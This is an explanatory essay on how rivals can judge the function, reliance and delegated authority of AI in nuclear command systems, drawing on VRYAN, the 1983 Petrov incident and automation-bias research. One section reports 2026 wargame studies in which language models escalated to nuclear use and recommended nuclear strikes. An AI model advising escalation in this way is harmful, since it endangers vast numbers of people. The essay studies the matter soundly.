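# Uncertainty about an adversary's AI-enabled nuclear forces: how they work, how far they rely on AI, and what machines may decide

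## Nuclear command, AI, and what a rival needs to know

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has a system of sensors, networks, people and procedures that its leaders would use to learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The United States and the Soviet Union began to automate parts of theirs in the 1960s. Nuclear-armed states are now working out where they might use newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI), both in NC3 and in the ordinary military systems around it.

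AI in nuclear command changes what a rival needs to find out. A state can photograph another's missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports from orbit and arrive at a fair count of the weapons. But satellite images don't show how a warning program tells a missile from a harmless rocket, how far the officers on duty trust the program, or whether a launch could go ahead without them. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that outsiders cannot verify AI as they can verify missiles, because AI is an umbrella term for techniques that engineers can add to almost any equipment. In 2025, Dan Smith, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), said, "The old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice," as quoted in the Northeast Herald's *New study shows use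 of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk*.

### From sensor to launch

A nuclear launch would be the last step in a process that begins with early warning. In early warning, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, radars track objects in flight, and analysts assess whether the signals amount to an attack. The United States requires two independent systems to both indicate an attack, a policy known as dual phenomenology (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*).

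The assessment goes up to whoever has the authority to decide. In France, Russia and the United States that is the national leader alone, while China may require a collective body to agree, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025). Any order then travels over protected links to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who carry it out. Leaders might have days or weeks for all this, or only minutes if their state keeps the option of launching on warning, before the incoming warheads land.

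Real NC3 systems are more complicated than the diagram suggests. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate ones, according to Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A government also can't work out a rival's arrangements by looking at its own. In their summary of a workshop of fifty NC3 specialists, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) found that national systems differ in their technology and in the institutions that run them, and that no common standard of performance exists.

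A nuclear command chain must be designed so that the weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. Positive control covers the measures that make a proper order take effect, such as radio links that survive an attack and crews who are ready to act. Negative control covers the measures that prevent a launch without such an order, such as locks, codes, and storing warheads apart from their missiles.

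Responding quickly to an attack and preventing an unwanted launch are conflicting goals, as Arceneaux (2023) shows in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. A leader who authorizes field commanders in advance shortens the response time but removes layers of approval, which makes an unwanted launch more likely. Close supervision of every step lowers that danger but leaves the arsenal more vulnerable to a first strike on the weapons or the leadership. All states must hand over the ability to fire at some point, because soldiers and sailors operate the weapons. Arceneaux therefore thinks it is useful to ask whether they do so in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one.

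Automation can strengthen positive control, for example by getting an order to a submarine faster, or negative control, for example by filtering out false alarms. A state that learns a rival has "put AI in its nuclear command" still knows very little until it learns which of these jobs the AI does.

### Why the other side's command system matters

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks are meant to remove that ability by destroying an opponent's nuclear forces or their command system. The command system is a target because surviving missiles are of little use if nobody can order their launch. Arceneaux faults much of the literature on nuclear strategy for overlooking this vulnerability and treating a secure second strike as easy to obtain.

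Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Some definitions, including that of Boulanin and colleagues, also require that no state have an incentive to build up its arsenal. A state can upset this stability without firing a weapon. Suppose a government comes to believe that its rival can track its mobile missile launchers from the air in real time. In the next crisis, its leaders will wonder whether to use those missiles early or risk losing them. The belief has this effect whether or not it is true, and Boulanin and colleagues argue that a rival's investment in AI alone could create this belief, years before any working system exists.

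Writers on the subject distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation to nuclear use. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for example when leaders who think an attack is imminent decide to strike first. It is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but does not foresee that the act will lead to escalation. For example, the United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy that disabled one to win a conventional battle might appear to Washington to be preparing a nuclear strike. Escalation is accidental when the act itself was mistaken or unauthorized, such as a launch in response to a faulty sensor's false warning.

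These types of escalation can overlap. A president who orders retaliation for an attack that never happened is acting deliberately, but on a mistaken belief. The distinction still matters because ignorance about a rival bears most directly on inadvertent escalation. Nobody can foresee the effect of an act without some idea of how the other side's sensors and software will process it and how its officers will interpret it.

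### Rules, learned models and language models

Whether nuclear command already contains AI depends largely on what counts as AI. Wehsener and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it did, counting the automated processing of sensor data, which is decades old. Two years later Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. The political scientist Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works and becomes routine, which adds to the confusion.

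In rule-based automation, programmers write rules that specify what output to produce when the input meets certain conditions. From the 1960s, both superpowers pursued such automation to process warning data, plan the transmission of launch orders, arrange the refuelling of bombers in flight and guide missiles. Perimetr, the Soviet system for guaranteeing retaliation, checked a short list of if–then conditions. When rule-based systems fail, engineers can usually find out why, because they can inspect the rules and the hardware. In June 1980, for example, US computers falsely indicated a Soviet nuclear attack, and investigators traced the error to a single failed chip.

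In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than programmers writing the rules it applies. A classifier, for example, learns to sort inputs into categories such as "missile" and "not a missile", often with a confidence score. Boulanin and colleagues compare the resulting program to a black box because designers can observe its inputs and outputs but struggle to explain the computation between them, or to predict how it will respond to inputs unlike the training examples. This unpredictability is hard to avoid in nuclear warning. Horowitz points out that there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train on simulated ones.

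Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge quantities of text to produce text in reply to text. The same model can summarize intelligence reports, answer questions about them and draft options for a commander. This breadth makes the models useful, but it also makes their role hard to determine. SIPRI warns that operators may overrate what such a model can do because it is easy to converse with. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) records serious doubts that large models are suitable for anything that affects nuclear decisions.

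Autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, is distinct from the sophistication of its software. Intercontinental missiles steer themselves to their targets after launch, and did so long before machine learning was of much practical use. A weapon can therefore be highly autonomous while running on simple rules, and a sophisticated model may only display text for an analyst to read.

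### Where AI could enter the chain

Early warning is the most natural place for machine learning because the task is to recognize patterns in large flows of data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes US warning systems as semi-automated, with interpretation left to human operators. Work is under way to automate more of the process. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not, with the aim of reducing false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and identify connections that analysts might miss. Both projects are close enough to nuclear warning to make Shanahan's "no evidence" look less certain than it did in 2025.

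Decision-support systems operate between warning and decision. They are software that filters information, assesses a situation or recommends options to a human who decides. SIPRI divides their work into describing what is happening, predicting what will happen and prescribing what to do. The predictions vary greatly in quality. A program can calculate a ballistic missile's impact point well because physics determines it, but it has to infer from actions whether the government that fired the missile means to start a nuclear war. A leader who receives both estimates on the same screen may not notice how much weaker the second one is.

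AI has less to offer in the command links. Boulanin and colleagues did not expect it to transform them in the near term, partly because the links are already heavily automated and partly because ordinary rule-based software would be enough to automate them further. Nuclear organizations are also cautious about new technology. The US nuclear force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate its operations until 2019. Machine learning might still help protect communications against jamming and cyberattack, and it could improve the navigation of cruise missiles or uncrewed vehicles. The SIPRI Yearbook for 2026, as reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), describes growing uncertainty about AI in nuclear command and a belief that states have so far confined it to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

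AI is perhaps most likely to influence nuclear decisions through conventional intelligence, which is outside NC3 and already uses AI widely. Shanahan gives the examples of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses computer vision, and of language models that staff use to frame problems and analyse missions. An image classifier might wrongly flag an unusual movement of missile launchers. An analyst might then ask a language model to summarize the week's reports, and the summary might reach a president's advisers with no sign that AI had shaped it. The error could affect their advice even if NC3 itself used no AI. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options. If officials inside a government need such a rule to track AI's influence, rivals are unlikely to track it any better from outside.

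### The claim and its three unknowns

Because of these difficulties, many analysts argue that when a nuclear-armed state uses AI in or around its nuclear forces, its rivals become less sure how those forces will behave, and that this uncertainty makes nuclear war more likely. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* makes a similar claim, that AI introduces uncertainty that could weaken deterrence and raise the risk of escalation. Shanahan argues that the perception alone of AI in a state's nuclear command could be destabilizing. Horowitz objects that such arguments tend to make pessimistic assumptions about how people respond to uncertainty. Leaders who know that an algorithm might fail could also act more cautiously.

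"Uncertainty about AI" has at least three parts, and the claim is hard to judge without separating them. To see the difference, suppose that a state installs a classifier in its early-warning centre that takes in infrared satellite data and reports the probability that a missile has been launched.

Function is what the system does with the inputs it may receive, including how often it fails and in what way. The rival would want to know whether the classifier might mistake a space launch for an attack, or a salvo of conventional missiles for a nuclear one. The state that owns the classifier may not know either, in which case even a spy who copied all of its documents could not fully answer the question.

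The owner relies on the system to the extent that its decisions would differ, or its forces would fail to operate, without it. Officers in one warning centre may check the classifier's output against radar and overrule it freely, while officers in another may have stopped looking at anything but the classifier. If both centres run the same program, a rival could not tell from a copy of the code which kind of centre it faced.

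Delegation is the transfer of authority to act, under stated conditions, from the national leader to a subordinate or a machine. The classifier's output might only appear on a display, or it might automatically raise the missile force's alert level or start a launch procedure. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the specified action until a person approves it.

A rival that knows how an AI system works, how far officers rely on it, or what it may decide still knows little about the other two. A classifier that raises a false alarm every week does little harm if officers ignore it and no other system acts on its alarms. A far more accurate classifier could be much more dangerous if it were connected directly to a launch procedure, because nobody would be in a position to correct its rare mistakes. If a government truthfully promises to keep a human in the loop, its rival learns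 what the machine may decide but not how far the human relies on it, since the human might approve whatever the machine reports.

The rival needs the three answers for different decisions. How the system works affects which of the rival's own exercises, test launches or conventional strikes could set off a false alarm. If the rival is thinking of jamming or hacking the warning system, it needs to know how far officers rely on the AI. Officers with other sources to consult might carry on much as before, but those who had come to depend on the classifier might be blinded or assume the worst. What machines may decide matters most to a government tempted to attack the other side's leadership, because it could determine whether the attack prevents retaliation or triggers it.

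## How the adversary's AI systems function

A state does not fully know how its own warning program will behave, and its rival lacks some of the information that the state does have.

Espionage can reduce some of a rival's uncertainty about the program. A spy might steal its test results, training data and alarm thresholds. But no document records how the program responds to a real nuclear attack, because nobody has run it on one. A rival with a stolen copy could run its own tests, and might find flaws the owner had missed, because the rival knows its own missiles and decoys better. It would still have to guess what else the program would receive in a war, such as data from damaged satellites or the tracks of hundreds of conventional missiles.

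Missiles are easier to check than AI systems. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance that an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are trying to explain the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

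### Why owners do not fully know their own systems

Developers have to train warning software on simulated attacks, and a simulation reflects its designers' assumptions about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where and in what order. If the test cases also come from the simulation, a high score shows only that the software recognizes the kind of attack the designers imagined. Missile tests and space launches provide some real data, but mostly on single launches in peacetime.

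Learned models are also brittle, meaning they can perform well on familiar inputs but fail badly on unfamiliar ones. War would produce many unfamiliar inputs, including jamming, debris, large fires and gaps left by lost sensors. A standard classifier still assigns such an input to one of its categories, sometimes with high confidence. Older software had a similar weakness. In 1983, the Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for five US missiles. Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an enemy could also create misleading inputs on purpose.

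When a learned model fails, investigators may not find a single faulty part like the chip that caused the false missile warnings of June 1980. A classifier that reports a 97% probability of a missile launch gives no reasons, and it computes that figure from millions of internal values, none of which is the faulty part. A language model will give reasons if asked, but they may not describe the computation that produced its answer.

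Each update can change the system's behaviour again. Retraining adjusts numerical values throughout the model, so correcting one kind of error can alter responses to inputs that the engineers had already tested. The old test results then describe a version that is no longer in use, and a stolen copy of that version becomes less useful.

These problems grow when several models use one another's outputs. Shanahan warns that errors could pass from system to system and that linked models could behave in ways nobody programmed. He writes that no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis. Exercises and wargames are therefore essential but cannot show for certain how the combined system would perform.

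States do have reasons to be careful with their own AI systems. Horowitz argues that armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military. A state that knows it does not understand its software well may keep it away from the most dangerous tasks. That would make the software safer, but a rival would still have to trust that the state was being careful.

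### What an alarm would be worth

A warning system's false-alarm rate matters more than almost any other fact about it because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000 and that the system detects 99% of attacks. On a day without an attack, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which works out to about one false alarm every three years.

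Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so any one alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 100,000 instead, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the 99 real ones, and an alarm would be about 50% likely to be real. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

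probability that an alarm is real = (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ [(chance of attack × detection rate) + (chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a rival is planning a missile test that might set off the system. Officers who know that 99 alarms in 100 are false will probably wait for other evidence. Officers who think an alarm has an even chance of being real may wake the national leader and move missile launchers out of their bases. A rival that doesn't know the false-alarm rate can't predict which response to expect, even if it knows that the system catches 99% of attacks.

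The owner may not know the false-alarm rate either. The worse of the two systems has about a one-in-three chance of running for its first three years without a false alarm, so a short clean record does not distinguish it from the better one. The better system would raise a false alarm about once in 270 years, too rarely for anyone to confirm the rate by observation. Engineers can run it on millions of simulated days, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

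Even a long record would measure the false-alarm rate only on peacetime inputs. In a crisis, both the chance of attack and the false-alarm rate could change. Suppose leaders put the chance of attack on a given day at 1 in 100. If the false-alarm rate were still 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. But if unusual military activity had raised the false-alarm rate to 1 in 20, an alarm would be only about 17% likely to be real, and officers who relied on the peacetime rate would overestimate that likelihood more than fivefold.

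A second warning system helps if its errors are independent of the first's, which is why the US requires two independent indications of attack. If two independent systems each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. With the original peacetime chance of attack, a joint alarm would then be about 91% likely to be real. But if developers had trained both systems on the same simulated attacks, the two might make the same mistakes, and the second alarm would add little. A rival would therefore also need to know whether the systems shared training data.

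### VRYAN, a Soviet forecast of surprise attack

In the late 1970s the Soviet KGB began running a computer model to warn of an American first strike. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that the US government released in censored form in 2015.

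VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data into a single score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. It contained no machine learning. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 but preferred 70. Below 40, they thought, the country would be dangerously inferior and the United States might be tempted to attack. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, received monthly reports. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. According to a passage whose source the censors removed, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, or that the model was tied to military operations.

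The KGB had no good way to check whether 40 was the right threshold, because the United States had never launched a surprise nuclear attack. The designers reportedly chose factors they believed had decided the Second World War. They also built in the premise that decisive superiority might lead the Americans to strike, so the model could measure the balance of power but not test that premise.

The information the KGB collected alongside the model was selective too, because fear of an attack determined what it looked for. In 1981 it ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of preparations for a nuclear attack. The deadlines were so short that some officers thought the resulting instructions were badly conceived. Because officers had been ordered to find such signs, they reported some, and the London station's reports reinforced fears in Moscow. US analysts later thought the computer's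 results might also have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

American intelligence learned of all this slowly. By 1984 it knew that KGB and Czechoslovak stations had orders to look for war preparations, but it still stated in two formal estimates that year that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In July 1985 Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who had fallen under suspicion in Moscow, escaped to Britain and described the collection effort in detail. American intelligence learned of the computer model only in the spring of 1987, at least seven years after it had started running. In a 1988 estimate, analysts accepted the reports as reliable, but they discussed VRYAN in an annex that very few officials could read.

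Even in 1990 the Board did not have the individual data items. By then US intelligence had run simulations approximating VRYAN, and from these the Board inferred that the model would have shown Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, delivering only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. This was a reasonable reconstruction of the model's estimate of the military balance, but it came years after the danger had passed.

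The evidence on VRYAN is incomplete, and its existence is better established than its influence. A CIA history (1997) noted that some observers had dismissed the Soviet alert as disinformation, but judged it closer to the truth that the fears were genuine. More Soviet documents have appeared since, including a 1984 letter, published by the National Security Archive (2018), in which the head of the KGB called detecting a real threat of nuclear attack the KGB's most important activity. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, historians still disagree about whether US and NATO activities at the time justified Soviet fears.

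### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models may respond differently to the same data, whereas a weighted index like VRYAN should at least return the same score each time. Researchers have begun to test how these models respond to nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these experiments. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

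On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers or ranks. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% risk of an "accident", in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

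In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed area. The models differed in how far they escalated. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level or a higher one. A game between a model and itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
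|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and the accident rule twice raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its appearances in scenarios without a deadline and in all of its appearances in scenarios with one. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a large conventional operation on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini's record of its opponent's behaviour was accurate, but it came from earlier in the game, when defeat was not yet imminent. A state that watched a rival's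 AI only in exercises could make the same mistake.

Payne's percentages are less useful for estimating how often such models would use nuclear weapons elsewhere, because the game favoured aggressive play by awarding territory to whichever side escalated further. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

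Models also escalated in earlier wargames, though usually with less nuclear use. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but rarely took violent or nuclear actions. Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated US–China crisis could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and that the models' responses changed with the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

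Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this inconsistency on a much larger scale. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the details, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both a non-nuclear option and a nuclear one (threatening or using nuclear weapons).

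The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Some of the inconsistency between runs came from a standard setting that makes models choose their words partly at random. An operator could reduce that randomness, but more consistent advice would not necessarily be safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

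The language a model works in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional state that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win the game at once. In a version where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the prompt kept in English, the rate was 93% when the model was also told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models showed no such effect and recommended launching in most runs in every language.

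All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results differed widely. The model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions on escalation. It escalated to at least tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, and it launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's scenario. These figures are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many more chances to escalate than a single question. Still, a government that had seen only one of the studies would have been badly prepared for the results of the other two.

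None of these experiments can show how often a system in military use would recommend a nuclear strike. A defence ministry would give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, and might train it further. Jensen and colleagues therefore call for testing each system separately, as its users have configured it. Payne also stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Newer versions have since replaced the tested models, as Payne expected. The experiments are better evidence that a model's advice can depend on details outsiders would rarely know, such as a deadline or the wording of an instruction. Learning which commercial model a rival's planners use would therefore reveal little about the advice they receive.

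### Are human leaders any easier to predict?

One objection is that human leaders are opaque too, so AI may add nothing new. VRYAN's history gives this some support. The United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions when it wrote its confident estimates in 1984, and the Board warned that analysts in such a position tend to assume that their adversaries think as they do. Three Soviet general secretaries also died between November 1982 and March 1985, and each succession could have changed Soviet behaviour at least as much as a software update. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes in war, some of which algorithms might prevent.

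Software is easier to study than people in that its owner can run a program through the same crisis thousands of times, which nobody can do with a president. The inconsistency of language models does not show that human advisers are more reliable, because Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, who might also have changed their answers.

Rivals have sources of information about human leaders that they lack for software, including decades of speeches, negotiations and past crises, and their own experience of being human. Payne suggests that intense fear influenced both Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that language models may not inherit the restraint that comes from such fear. This is speculative, and Payne acknowledges that the world may have avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly by luck. Software errors can also spread more widely than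 human ones, because copies of the same program are likely to make the same mistake when given the same data, whereas analysts may misjudge a radar track in different ways.

Uncertainty about software usually adds to uncertainty about leaders. To predict Soviet behaviour in 1984, American analysts would have had to know both what score the Soviet computer model VRYAN was producing and what the Politburo would do about it. They did not yet know that the model existed. Six years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board knew the score and the threshold but still could not say how far VRYAN had influenced the Politburo.

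## How much the adversary relies on AI

One test of whether a state relies on a system is whether its decisions would differ without it, as in the question of whether the Politburo's decisions depended on VRYAN. The other is whether the state's forces could still operate without it. A state can rely on a system by one test but not the other.

A program that schedules tanker aircraft to refuel nuclear bombers in flight would not affect a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But if the program failed and nobody remembered how to draw up the schedule by hand, some bombers could not reach their targets. By contrast, if a language model that summarizes intelligence for the president's advisers failed, staff could go back to writing the summaries themselves. But while the model works, one misleading sentence could change the advice the president hears.

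A defence ministry can apply both tests to itself, at least roughly, but a rival cannot apply either test to it. In an exercise, the ministry can give the software to half the teams and compare their decisions with those of the other half. It can also switch the software off without notice and see what stops working.

Evidence that another state has an AI system does not show that the state relies on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, boasted on social media that it had located more than 100 US warships within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications. Even if every position was accurate, the claim would not show whether any Chinese commander uses the data or would decide differently without it.

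A state can also rely heavily on a machine without giving it any authority. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas members as bombing targets. Early in the Gaza war, soldiers had to approve Lavender's choices but often acted as a "rubber stamp", although the system was reportedly wrong as much as 10% of the time. A truthful promise to keep a human in the loop would not have shown how heavily the soldiers relied on it.

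Reliance on AI is especially hard to observe because it affects behaviour only when the AI system and the other evidence disagree. When an AI classifier and the radar both show an empty sky, officers who check every source respond the same way as officers who look only at the classifier. A rival could watch two warning centres for years, one staffed by each kind of officer, and see no difference between them.

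### The officer on duty in September 1983

Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system that mistook sunlight for five American missiles in 1983, contained no machine learning. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer that night, had to interpret the alarm, and he did not report an attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, while Keating writes that he chose not to alert them.

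Petrov later said he judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the ground radars showed nothing, and he did not fully trust the new warning system. Only the radar evidence came from equipment that an outsider could have studied.

If American analysts had possessed the complete design of the satellites and the regulations of the warning centre, they might have discovered that sunlight could cause a false alarm. But based on the regulations, they would have wrongly expected the officer on duty to pass the alarm up the chain of command. More documents about the equipment would not have corrected that mistake.

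Petrov also said afterwards that his colleagues were career soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and that another officer would probably have reported an attack. If he was right, how much the Soviet Union relied on Oko that night depended on who was on duty. Even Soviet leaders could not have said in advance how far the officers at their warning centre would trust the satellites.

It is hard to know whether nuclear war would have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, though Horowitz thinks it easily could have. Officers above Petrov would also have had to judge his report, and radar would have contradicted it within minutes. But the KGB had been collecting signs of a coming American attack for two years, so some of those officers might have found the report easy to believe.

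One officer's judgment on one night is also weak evidence that people generally catch machine errors. Petrov is famous because he doubted an alarm that turned out to be false. If the alarm had been real, his country would have lost its warning because of the same doubt.

Petrov doubted Oko partly because it was new, so a better system might have been more dangerous that night. An officer whose system had run for ten years without a false alarm would have had less reason to question its first one. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position will leave the judgement to the machine, and that a state that trusts its algorithms completely will cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether.

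### How far people trust machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own training. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than others who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile crews similarly put too much faith in their system's identification of friend and foe and shot down friendly aircraft.

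To find out who is most susceptible, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants tried to identify aircraft on their own, then could change their answers after seeing advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

Knowledge of AI strongly affected how much people trusted the algorithm's advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

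A tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, seemed to point the other way. Wehsener and colleagues asked AI researchers and policy specialists to play national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role in nuclear command grew with each round. It began in separate systems, then merged their data into one stream, then used that stream to advise the leadership, and finally helped to choose targets. The organisers also had the adversary build its own AI and attack the players' decision-support software.

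The players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. They asked for accuracy figures, information about the data and proof of testing. They had little concern about an algorithm for limiting casualties, but many objected to one that analysed the risk of escalation. Some wanted to treat the systems as demonstrations and to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. But several warned that people may also overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The exercise did not measure how large the difference in trust was, and Wehsener and colleagues recommend studying it further.

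The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because Horowitz and Kahn observed whether people changed their answers, whereas the exercise recorded what players said in a discussion. A player who speaks sceptically about an algorithm in a discussion might still accept its answer when tired and short of time. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to worsen automation bias, and a discussion among specialists involves little of any of these.

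The people were different too. Wehsener and colleagues believe the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which questions to ask. The policy specialists also distrusted the systems, but because they found them hard to understand. The group may have come mostly from the two ends of Horowitz and Kahn's range, with few people from the middle, where automation bias is most common. Officers who use a program every day without knowing much about how it works might well fall in the middle.

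The stakes may also explain some of the players' reluctance to rely on AI. Other research has found that people grow more wary of algorithms as decisions become more serious, and the players were advising a president in a nuclear crisis. Even so, they were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis to measure their accuracy, and some said they would test them but not use them. That distinction could be hard to maintain, because an adviser who has seen a system's estimate cannot easily ignore it.

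A government cannot predict from either study how a rival's warning officers would behave. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, and the specialists in the exercise faced no real war. But the studies show that the government would need to know what the officers understand about AI, how much time they have and what their superiors have told them to do with its output.

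Those instructions matter a great deal. A technical expert in the exercise distinguished between using an algorithm to generate hypotheses and using it to verify them. Officers who use it to generate hypotheses treat a result indicating that an attack is under way as an idea to check. When they use it for verification, they already suspect an attack and treat the same result as confirmation.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

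Trust also changes over time. In Horowitz's model, users' beliefs about a technology diverge from its actual performance and later converge with it. When a technology is new and fashionable, people think it works better than it does. Automation bias is most likely during this period, which Horowitz considers the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A warning centre might trust an algorithm trained on too little data, or a government might take chances in a crisis because it overrates its AI-assisted surveillance.

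Disappointments and accidents then reduce trust while the technology keeps improving, until people trust it less than they should. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. He cites a survey that found soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. Distrust can also be dangerous in nuclear warning, because officers who ignored a good algorithm could lose several minutes in which to recognize a false alarm and stop a mistake.

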